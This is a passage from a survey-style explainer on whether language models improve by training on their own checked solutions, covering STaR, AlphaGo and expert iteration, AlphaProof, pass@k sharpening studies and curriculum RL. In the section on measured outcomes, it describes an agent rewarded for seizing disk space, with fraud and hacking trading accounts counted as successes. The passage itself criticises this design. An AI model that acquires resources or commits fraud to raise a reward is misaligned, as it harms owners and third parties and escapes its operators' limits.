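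The loop is closely related to reinforcement learning with a checker. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives the answer y, and let r(y) be 1 if the checker accepts y and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that a single sample succeeds is then

P = sum over all answers y of p(y) × r(y)

Reinforcement learning changes the parameters in the direction that raises P fastest, which is called the gradient. The gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y), so

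gradient of P = average over samples of [r(y) × gradient of log p(y)]

Rejected answers have r = 0, so they contribute nothing to the update. The update therefore only raises the log-probability of accepted answers, as fine-tuning on them does. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this argument in *STaR* to describe their loop as an approximation to reinforcement learning. In practice, reinforcement learning draws fresh samples after every small change to the parameters, while the loop takes many training steps on one batch. Most reinforcement learning methods also subtract an average reward, which makes rejected answers less likely, whereas the loop discards them.

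If the model fitted the accepted answers perfectly, its new probability for each answer would be p(y) × r(y) / P. If P, its original chance of answering correctly, was 2%, every correct answer would become 50 times as likely and the probability of wrong answers would fall to zero. The correct answers would keep their relative proportions, so the model would become more reliable on that problem without gaining any new solutions. The loop leads to new solutions only if training on solved problems also raises the chance of solving others.

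### A ladder of difficulty

Suppose a model reliably solves problems at one level of difficulty and solves those at the next level 2% of the time. If it takes 64 samples per problem, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%, so it finds correct solutions to most problems at the next level. If training on these solutions makes the model reliable at that level and raises its success rate on the level above to 2%, it can repeat the process.

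Now suppose that the original model's chance of success falls by a factor of 50 with each further level. Its chance at the fourth level up is 0.02⁴, so a single success would take about 6 million samples on average. If 1,000 accepted answers were enough for the model to master a level, training it on the four levels in turn would take about 200,000 samples, and the final model would solve the fourth level reliably.

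A model trained on its own solutions stops improving when the next available problems are too much harder than the ones it can already solve. If its success rate on them is one in a million, 64 samples have about a 0.006% chance of containing a correct answer. Even 64 attempts at each of 10,000 such problems would have only a 47% chance of producing any success, and one success is far too little to train on.

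Zelikman and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they taught GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to add numbers of one to five digits. The model wrote out its working digit by digit, and at first it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. In the plain version of the loop, accuracy rose in stages, and the model generally did badly on sums of a given length until it did well on sums one digit shorter.

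In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained models to add numbers of up to 10 digits, then trained them on their own answers to gradually longer sums. The models reached 100 digits, and their progress showed no sign of levelling off. In some tasks, keeping only the correct answers for training made performance on harder problems improve exponentially from round to round.

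These results show that training a model on its own solutions works when the levels of difficulty are close together. Addition is unusually favourable because a longer sum repeats the same step more times. An open problem may have no slightly easier version for the model to learn from first.

### Go and Hex

The best-known evidence that a system can surpass the people it learned from in this way comes from the board game Go. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes how a network in DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict expert moves from 30 million positions in human games, then improved by reinforcement learning. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the professional commentators, and some first thought it was a mistake.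 Based on what it had learned from human games, AlphaGo estimated that a person would play that move about once in 10,000 times. The move was therefore out of distribution for human play, but AlphaGo's search chose it because it led to good positions.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) trained without human games, starting with only the rules and random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. It rediscovered many standard opening sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later favored some variations that professionals had not known.

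AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so the score of 100 to 0 doesn't measure the effect of human data alone. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used much the same network and training method, though it began from human games and had some hand-designed inputs. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Human games were clearly unnecessary in Go, but this match doesn't show that they did harm.

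Anthony and colleagues independently developed the same kind of training, which they called expert iteration, and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The "apprentice" is a network that picks a move immediately, and the "expert" is a tree search that plays out 10,000 simulated games before each move. The apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, the expert finds good moves in them, and the apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices. The improved apprentice then guides the next round of searches.

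This guidance helped far more than extra computation. A search guided by an early apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without one, while doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search won it only 56%. Later apprentices, choosing moves without any search, easily beat experts from earlier in training. The final system won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion program with hand-written Hex knowledge, and 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many simulations. A newer, stronger version of MoHex was not available for testing.

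In expert iteration, the expert is a search that finds better moves than the network does alone, and the network learns to play those moves. Sampling answers from a language model and filtering them is a much weaker expert, because the accepted answers are only the best of what the model already writes.

Games also have several features that most language tasks lack. The rules determine the result of every finished game without error and with almost no computation. They also let a program work out exactly which position each move leads to, and every game produces new positions. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player. An opponent of equal strength loses about half the time, so a player never faces a success rate of one in a million, however strong it becomes. Nobody has written a comparable rule for judging a business plan or a theory of history, and self-play does not produce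 one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, accordingly limits its conclusion about ability beyond the human level to board games.

### From games to language models

In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman and colleagues applied the loop to questions in ordinary language. Given a few worked examples, GPT-J wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each training question. They kept the responses whose answers matched the known ones, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process.

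The plain loop stalled once the model stopped solving new training problems, because it learned nothing from failed attempts. Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed, as a hint, and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. They then removed the hint and trained the model as if it had produced the reasoning without help. With hints, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% in one round, and the model learned to add numbers of several lengths at once. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two other tests, one of common sense and one of school mathematics.

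| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Trained on the correct answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after training on the answers alone. All these scores are very low by 2026 standards, but the gains came from only about ten examples of reasoning written by people and a list of answers.

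The hints can't help with an open problem, because nobody knows the answer to put in them. Checking only the final answer also accepts bad reasoning. CommonsenseQA offers five choices, so a nonsensical argument still passes 20% of the time by chance. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at a higher temperature made this worse. They also found that GPT-2, a smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition.

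Singh and colleagues dropped the hints, which had produced more solutions with correct answers but wrong reasoning in their early trials. Instead, they sampled many answers per problem, and they used much larger models from Google's PaLM 2 family. For training, they used 7,500 competition mathematics problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming tasks from APPS. Training on the models' own accepted solutions worked better than training on solutions written by people, and larger models gained more.

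A model may learn more from its own solutions than from human ones because its own are closer to how it writes, or because it can produce many per problem. Either way, this result is evidence against the idea that human examples are the best training data. But the gains shrank after a couple of rounds. Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were overfitting to the small, fixed set of training problems.

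### Supplying the problems

Playing a game produces new positions to learn from, but a theorem prover has to be given theorems to prove. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a system that generates theorems from random geometric figures. A deduction program derives everything it can about each figure, then traces each conclusion back to the premises it depends on. Some proofs use points that the theorem doesn't mention, and a language model learns from these proofs when to add a point to a diagram. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 recent olympiad problems, while the best earlier method solved 10.

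This works for the same reason as Yudkowsky's list of primes and their products. The program produces the proof first and the problem afterwards, so it never has to solve the problem. The proofs are synthetic data, but they aren't solutions the language model found itself, because the deduction program wrote them.

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, learns from proofs that it finds itself. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that proving has no single starting position from which self-play could reach every other position, so they needed a vast collection of problems. A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary mathematical text into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the mistranslated statements.

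AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from about 300,000 proof steps that people wrote in Lean. In the main stage, a scheduling program repeatedly picked a statement and set the system to either prove or disprove it. The network suggested steps, a tree search explored them, and Lean checked the result. Only attempts that ended in a complete proof or disproof were added to the training data. They made up 90% of each batch, and human proofs made up the other 10%.

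To keep the problems hard but within reach, the scheduler favoured statements that were new or that the system solved on some attempts but not others. It gave low priority to those the system always or never solved, and it allowed more search after a failure. This stage used about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU is one of Google's AI processors. By the end, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 search steps each. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

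To help AlphaProof work up to the hardest problems, Google's Gemini model writes variants of each target problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. It then writes more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof trains on its proofs of these variants while it keeps trying to solve the target problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in two sets kept out of training.

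| Average computation per problem | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam university competition |
|---|---|---|
| Search for 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search for 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants for 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants for 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Giving the search 360 times as much computation added about 11 points on each set. Training on variants added another 15 to 17 points but used up to 1,000 times as much computation as the larger search, so the table can't show how well search alone would have done with the same amount.

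In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry had together solved four of that year's six IMO problems. People had translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof proved three, including one that only five human contestants solved, after training for two to three days on variants of each problem. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof did not solve either of the two combinatorics problems.

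Hubert and colleagues say that competition problems stay within a fixed library of concepts, while research also involves adding to it. AlphaProof is evidence that training a model on proofs it has found itself leads to new compositions of existing concepts. It was not built to invent concepts, and its score doesn't reward doing so.

Absolute Zero, which researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere released in 2025, needs no human collection of problems for its reinforcement learning. One model both sets and solves small programming puzzles. Given two of the three items program, input and output, it has to work out the third, although when the program is missing it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs. A computer runs the code to check each answer. If the model solves a puzzle in a share s of its attempts, the reward for having set it is

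1 − s if s is above 0, and 0 if s is 0

A puzzle that the model always solves also earns no reward, so the puzzles that earn the most are those it can only just solve. However, a few attempts aren't enough to tell exactly which puzzles these are. If the model's true success rate on a puzzle is 2%, eight attempts will all fail about 85% of the time, making the puzzle look impossible.

Absolute Zero raised the average score on outside tests of coding and mathematics by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. "Zero" refers only to this stage of training. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, these models had already been pretrained on a huge amount of human text and code.

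### Training during a single search

AlphaProof uses variants to focus all the training on one target problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a system that trains a model directly on its attempts at the target itself. TTT-Discover searches over programs much as AlphaEvolve does, but it also updates the model's parameters after every batch of attempts. A full run has 50 batches of 512 attempts and costs about $500 with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

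Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score. A discovery needs only one excellent result, so TTT-Discover gives most weight to the best attempts. An attempt with score R gets the weight

w = e^(βR) / average of e^(βR) over the attempts

where a larger β favours the top scores more strongly. Suppose three programs score 1 and a fourth scores 2. Weighting them by their scores would give the best program 40% of the total weight. With β = 3, it gets 87%. The system adjusts β as it goes, because a high value early on makes training unstable.

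Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the effect of training from the effect of building on earlier programs. The task was to speed up a calculation used in protein-structure prediction on an Nvidia H100 processor. The fastest program written by a human took 1,371 microseconds. The table gives the time in microseconds of the fastest program from each run.

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier programs |
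|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training during the search | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training alone made almost no difference. Building on earlier programs cut the time by 61%, and adding training cut it by a further 42%, enough to beat the human record. These results come from one task, and luck affects which program a run finds, but the differences are large. On this task, training helped once search had found programs that the model could improve further.

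The system also improved the best known bound in a problem about overlapping sets of numbers that Erdős posed in 1955. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924, and TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876. However, the same model without this training also beat AlphaEvolve, reaching 0.380906 in 25,600 independent samples, so the training improved the result but was not needed to break the record. The system's entries would have come first in two programming contests that had already finished. It fell short of the record in another mathematical problem, and it did not significantly beat the best human entry in a second speed competition.

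The speed competition's organisers judged that the winning program used a strategy similar to the best human ones and carried it out better. This fits the pattern of AlphaEvolve's results.

TTT-Discover needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve. A proof is either right or wrong, so until the first success every attempt gets the same score, and training can't favor one over another. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this the most important problem for future work. AlphaProof's variants are one way to address it, because some are easy enough to prove.

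Training for the best score can also narrow the search too early. *CURIO* (2026) adds a curiosity signal, learned from the model's own experience, that rewards exploration as well as a high score. On the Erdős problem and a circle-packing problem, its programs were more varied than TTT-Discover's at every training stage the researchers compared.

### Measured outcomes as the checker

Most human work has no proof assistant or test suite to judge it, but some of it has measurable results. In *Generalising from Self-Produced Data*, Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues (2025) propose using those results to check a model's solutions. They argue that a benchmark written by people could mark a truly new answer as wrong. Measuring the outcome avoids this problem because nobody has to know the right answer in advance.

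In an example from Alhajir and colleagues, a program tries to take over as much disk space as it can. One agent explores the computer system, another proposes a strategy, and a third writes the code. The amount of space gained is the reward, and the attempts and their rewards become training data. The easy space runs out first, so the program has to learn new skills to gain more. Alhajir and colleagues suggest followers on social media or the value of a trading account as more practical measures. They hope that filtering by results will also prevent model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that comes from training repeatedly on unfiltered model output.

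Alhajir and colleagues describe a framework and some initial tests but report no measured improvement, so their proposal remains a hypothesis. What a model learns this way would also depend heavily on how success is measured. They count any trick as a success unless it directly edits the number being measured, so buying followers and hacking the owner's other trading accounts both qualify. A model trained on these successes would get better at fraud. They call the disk-space version "essentially a predatory operating system" and consider it too hard to control to sell.

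Outcomes are also noisy. Suppose a model tries 1,000 worthless trading strategies, and each has an even chance of making money in a given month. About 500 will make money and pass the filter, and the model will train on them as if they worked. Requiring a profit ten months in a row would leave about one, but each test would then take most of a year. The proof checker Lean can reject a bad proof far sooner and doesn't accept one by luck.

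### Synthetic text without a test of success

Developers also train models on synthetic text that no checker has judged. In the doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) describes three limits that people place on AI systems: the supply of human text is limited, models learn inefficiently from small collections of text, and training relies on methods people have thought of. For small collections, Yang uses a model to expand the source text into more varied material, then trains on the expanded text.

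*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses links between documents to create new pretraining data. The method finds pairs of related texts in the corpus, such as a research paper and code that implements it. A model learns to write one text in a pair when given the other. It then writes new texts related to documents from the corpus, and a fresh model trains on both the original and new texts.

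In one test, Yang, Zhang and their colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. One model, trained 20 times on the same 10 billion tokens of real text, averaged 47.7% on a set of question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised the average by 2.3 points, while using 200 billion different real tokens raised it by 5.5 points. The synthetic text therefore gave about 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real data. For a model with 6 billion parameters and a larger training budget, the figure was 58%.

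The model that wrote the synthetic text had seen only the same 10 billion tokens, so the gain must come from making better use of the information already in them. Abreu and colleagues saw a similar effect when more varied wording of the same facts helped their model combine them. Synthetic text of this kind may well contain new combinations of ideas, but no step in the procedure filters out false statements or gives brilliant ideas more weight than dull paraphrases.

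## Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions the base model lacked

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and became stronger than any human Go player, so reinforcement learning can give a program abilities it didn't start with. But pretraining has already given a language model some chance of solving many of the problems before reinforcement learning with a checker begins. If the model's score then rises from 10% to 40%, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve now and then.

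Researchers test whether reinforcement learning adds solutions by giving the base and trained models many attempts at each problem and plotting pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the base model eventually solves everything the trained model solves, training has only made existing solutions more likely, an effect called sharpening. If the trained model stays ahead at large k, it has probably gained solutions that the base model could hardly ever produce.

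### How accuracy can rise while coverage shrinks

In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, the base model has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each of the first 20 and a 2% chance of solving each of the next 60. It never solves the last 20. After training, the model has a 95% chance per attempt on each of the first 20 and a 30% chance on each of 30 problems from the middle 60. It never solves the other 50.

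| Samples per problem | Base model solves (%) | Trained model solves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 48.3 |
| 32 | 48.6 | 50.0 |
| 64 | 63.5 | 50.0 |
| 256 | 79.7 | 50.0 |

The trained model is better for getting a single answer, because it is right two and a half times as often. But training shrank its coverage, the set of problems it solves at least once, by 30 problems. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. When a style of solution works on many training problems, training makes that style more likely on all problems, including those that need a different style.

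### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossing curves like these in mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, drawing 128 to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models led at first, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of samples and then overtook them. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples.

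They also tracked a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 sample | Training problems, 256 samples | New problems, 1 sample | New problems, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
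| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new problems, where coverage fell by more than 4 points. The later training mostly taught the model to repeat its successes on problems it had practised.

Individual problems show the same pattern. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a run of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

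Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. They found at least one sound chain of thought for five of the six problems they could judge. The curves also crossed in programming, where a solution can hardly pass a set of tests by luck.

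The comparison can also detect new abilities. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on chains of thought from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every number of samples, so base models don't always win at large k. Unlike this training, reinforcement learning uses only what the model itself writes.

Yue and colleagues go further and say that the trained models' reasoning paths all exist in the base models already. Their direct evidence is thin, because they measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers on just two AIME problems.

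### The theory of sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, studied models that improve without any outside checker. The model scores its own answers, for example by how probable it finds them, and training shifts it towards the high scores. If p(y) is the base model's probability of answer y and r(y) is the score, the ideal result of one common kind of training is

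new probability of y ∝ p(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where a smaller β lets the model move further from where it started. If the score is log p(y) and β is 1, this squares each probability and rescales them to add up to 1. Three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at about 66%, 24% and 11%. Accuracy improves if the model's favourite answer tends to be right, which Huang and colleagues found to be common on mathematics problems.

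This kind of sharpening makes the model's knowledge easier to get at, much as a vote among samples does, but it cannot create information the model lacks. A checker supplies information from outside, so the theory sets no ceiling on reinforcement learning with a checker. Still, the formula shows how hard it is to promote a very rare answer. If correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and β is 0.1, every correct answer gains a factor of about 22,000. That lifts a one-in-a-billion solution to only about one in 45,000, and in practice the model would first have to sample it.

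Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning a model on its own best samples works about as well as any method can in the worst case, if the base model already gives good answers enough probability. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can work without this condition. The theory therefore allows for reinforcement learning to add new solutions, but only through exploration.

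Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether making a base model's likely outputs even likelier could match reinforcement learning. They sampled from Qwen3-4B with its probabilities raised to the fourth power. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On AIME problems it gave no consistent gain, while reinforcement learning roughly doubled the base model's score. So the trained model had learned something from the checker that its original probabilities did not contain.

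Changing a small share of the base model's tokens recovered most of the gain from training. Zhang and colleagues let the base model write each answer, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% alone.

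With 256 samples per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of problems, the trained model 61.4% and the hybrid 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model had lost some of the base model's variety, so it failed to solve some problems on which its choices were evidently useful. Comparing coverage can therefore understate what a model has learned.

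### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also score higher just by finishing more of its answers within a test's token limit, because unfinished answers count as wrong. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, October 2026) accounted for this when comparing 20 released models with the models they were trained from. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and all of the starting models already wrote long chains of thought.

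Yang divides the change in one-sample accuracy into three parts:

- Finishing is the gain from completing more answers within the limit.
- Reliability is the gain from being right more often once an answer is complete.
- Reach is the gain on problems where the starting model completed all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong, minus the corresponding gain in the other direction.

Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Of the 24-point gain, finishing contributes (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.6, or 18 points, and reliability contributes 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.5), or 6 points. Yang calculates finishing and reliability only on problems outside the reach category, so that the three parts add up to the total gain.

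At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change from training. Raising the limit gave the base models much of the same benefit. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%, but the base models reached 80% with a 64,000-token limit.

Sixteen of the 20 models had trained with limits that their base models rarely hit. At those limits, reliability on physics problems rose in all 16 models, by an average of 3.2 points, and finishing hardly changed. Reach was at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

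It's important to subtract the problems that only the base model solved from those that only the trained model solved, because each model gets only eight attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts about 17% of the time, so each model will appear to solve some problems that the other can't. In one physics comparison, the trained models had 128 such successes and the base models had 153.

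Yang checked 144 of the trained models' apparent new successes in physics. On 121 of them, the base models got 56 more attempts per problem and solved 87. Another 22 no longer counted as new when both the base and trained models generated fresh answers, and nine differed only in how the answer was written. The remaining three still counted as new. Yang read the other 23 without resampling and counted two of them as new, for a total of five out of 144, or 3.5%.

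These results are strong evidence that the released models rarely solve problems beyond their base models' range, but Yang's definition of reach is strict. If the base model never solved a problem but left at least one of its eight attempts unfinished, a gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability, not as reach. Such problems account for between a tenth and a third of the gains. The main physics set also contained only problems that another base model could sometimes solve, which limited how much reach it could show, although a harder set without this filter gave similar figures.

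### Twenty-nine newly solved problems

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem. The base model solved 60% of them within four samples, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64.

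Du and colleagues chose problems that the base model had failed in a single attempt, when it always took the most probable token. With ordinary sampling, it got the same problems right 23.5% of the time. A single failed attempt therefore doesn't show that a problem was beyond the base model, and calling it "newly solved" after training can be misleading.

In a related model, much of the early gain came from better formatting. After brief training, the share of answers both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share correct in any format changed much less. When Du and colleagues trained the model for another 2,000 steps, accuracy in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Longer training thus improved the reasoning too, although this experiment doesn't show whether the model learned to solve problems that the base model never could.

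### When every attempt fails

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a mechanical reason for staying close to what the base model can do. In the most common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and training compares each answer's reward with the average of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

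Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group of G answers contains both successes and failures. If a single answer is correct with probability p, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With groups of eight, the chance that a group is useful is 57% when p is 10%, 7.7% when p is 1%, and 0.8% when p is 0.1%. When p is one in a million, about one group in 125,000 is useful. The model therefore learns least from the problems it rarely solves, which are the ones that could extend its abilities.

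Developers can restore the signal by making success more common. They can start with easier problems, so that success on them raises p on the harder ones, as in the ladder of difficulty described earlier. They can also put a hint in the prompt. If a solution has four steps and the model finds each one 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. With the first two steps in the prompt, it succeeds once in 100, and the share of useful groups rises from 0.08% to 7.7%. The model must later learn to solve the problem without the hint.

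Partial credit creates differences in reward between answers that all fail. Suppose eight programs fail, but one passes six of ten tests and the others pass two each. Rewarding the share of tests passed favours the program that passed six. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes rewards for the final outcome from rewards for each reasoning step, which give more information about where the model went wrong. However, partial credit can also reward a program for passing six tests by a method that will never pass all ten.

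### Training at the edge of a model's ability

Cai and colleagues designed a curriculum to address this problem. They first sampled each model 256 times per training problem to find the problems it rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the original model trained on those solutions before going through ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times with each of five models that had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

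On three sets of competition problems, the curriculum models' coverage at 256 samples was on average 9.8 points higher than the base models'. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered coverage by 0.5 points. By the paper's count, the curriculum models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had not solved, but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, for a net gain of 188.

This is the clearest expansion reported in these studies, but the evidence has several weaknesses. The teacher's solutions came from outside the model, so some of the gain may be distillation. A model that fails 256 times could still have up to a 1.2% chance of success per attempt, so it might solve some of the 226 problems with another 256 samples. For one model, the reported scores also imply that 53 problems were unsolved at the start, but the count is 86.

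The starting scores were suspiciously low as well. Qwen3-8B solved 23% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12% of the 2025 ones within 256 samples. Zhang and colleagues found that the pretrained version of that model, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, solved 68% of the AIME problems from four years. A tight limit on answer length could produce such low scores, in which case part of the gain in coverage might be what Yang calls finishing.

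Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning enlarges the set of problems a model can solve. Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, which had trained for 3,000 steps on a mixture that included science. At its training limit of 8,000 tokens, its gain in physics came from finishing more answers within the limit, but it also produced two of the five new physics successes that held up. If Yang had counted problems on which the base model never succeeded but sometimes ran out of tokens, ProRL v2's reach would have been 6.7 points, much higher than any other model's.

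Yang also tested two models that had trained with hints, QuestA and KnowRL. They had the highest reach of the 20 models on the harder physics set, but still below 2 points. KnowRL trained on QuestA's problems, so the choice of problems might explain their lead just as well as the hints.

### Learning to combine skills

The case for new abilities is stronger in experiments on composition. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial functions that transform strings, and concluded that reinforcement learning on nested functions taught the models a new skill built from old ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) used a set of artificial programming problems called DELTA, and reported that models learned procedures the base model had never used successfully.

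Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 10 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with (2 + 3) × (7 − 5), which joins two independent parts. Other expressions, such as 7 − (5 − (3 − 2)), nest each calculation inside the next. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and arrangements they had not seen. They learned balanced expressions before deeply nested ones, and remained weak when most of the calculation was on the right-hand side of the expression.

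The results depend heavily on the choice of training problems. In *OMEGA*, practising two skills separately rarely taught a model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on separate skills might not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks improved the separate skills too.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applied this to ordinary mathematics by joining pairs of problems, using the answer to the first as a number in the second. The table gives average accuracy on chains of three problems, which neither kind of training included.

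| Model size (billions of parameters) | Trained on single problems (%) | Trained on joined pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 | 58.5 | 78.4 |

The gains are large, but the models trained on single problems already solved between 40% and 70% of the chains. The experiment therefore shows that models can become much more reliable at combining steps, but not that they were unable to solve the longer chains before.

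In a controlled study, *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found no new methods from reinforcement learning. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 11. In some problems the model had to apply a series of operations to a number, which suits working forwards. In others it had to find the number that a series had started from, which suits working backwards.

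One version of the model learned only to work forwards, another learned only to work backwards, and a third was trained on both methods, applied at random. All three got about 80% of short problems right. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward model levelled off at about 60% and the backward model at about 50%, while the model trained on both reached at least 95%. This third model had learned which method to use for which problem. The other two never started using the method they lacked, although the checker would have rewarded it.

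Krishnamurthy and colleagues count better composition among the effects of reinforcement learning, but they treat it as an improvement of an existing method. Their disagreement with Yuan and colleagues is largely about what counts as one of the parts being combined. If the parts are single operations, a reliable procedure for nesting them is new, but if nesting is also a part, the model has only become better at it.

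### A learned strategy that disappears

A strategy that a model learns through reinforcement learning may also fail to carry over to new tasks. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a function and its output, and asked for several inputs that produce that output. For example, the function might replace each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output might be 22. One can either deduce that each digit must be 2 or 7, which gives 22, 27, 72 and 77 at once, or try all hundred two-digit strings.

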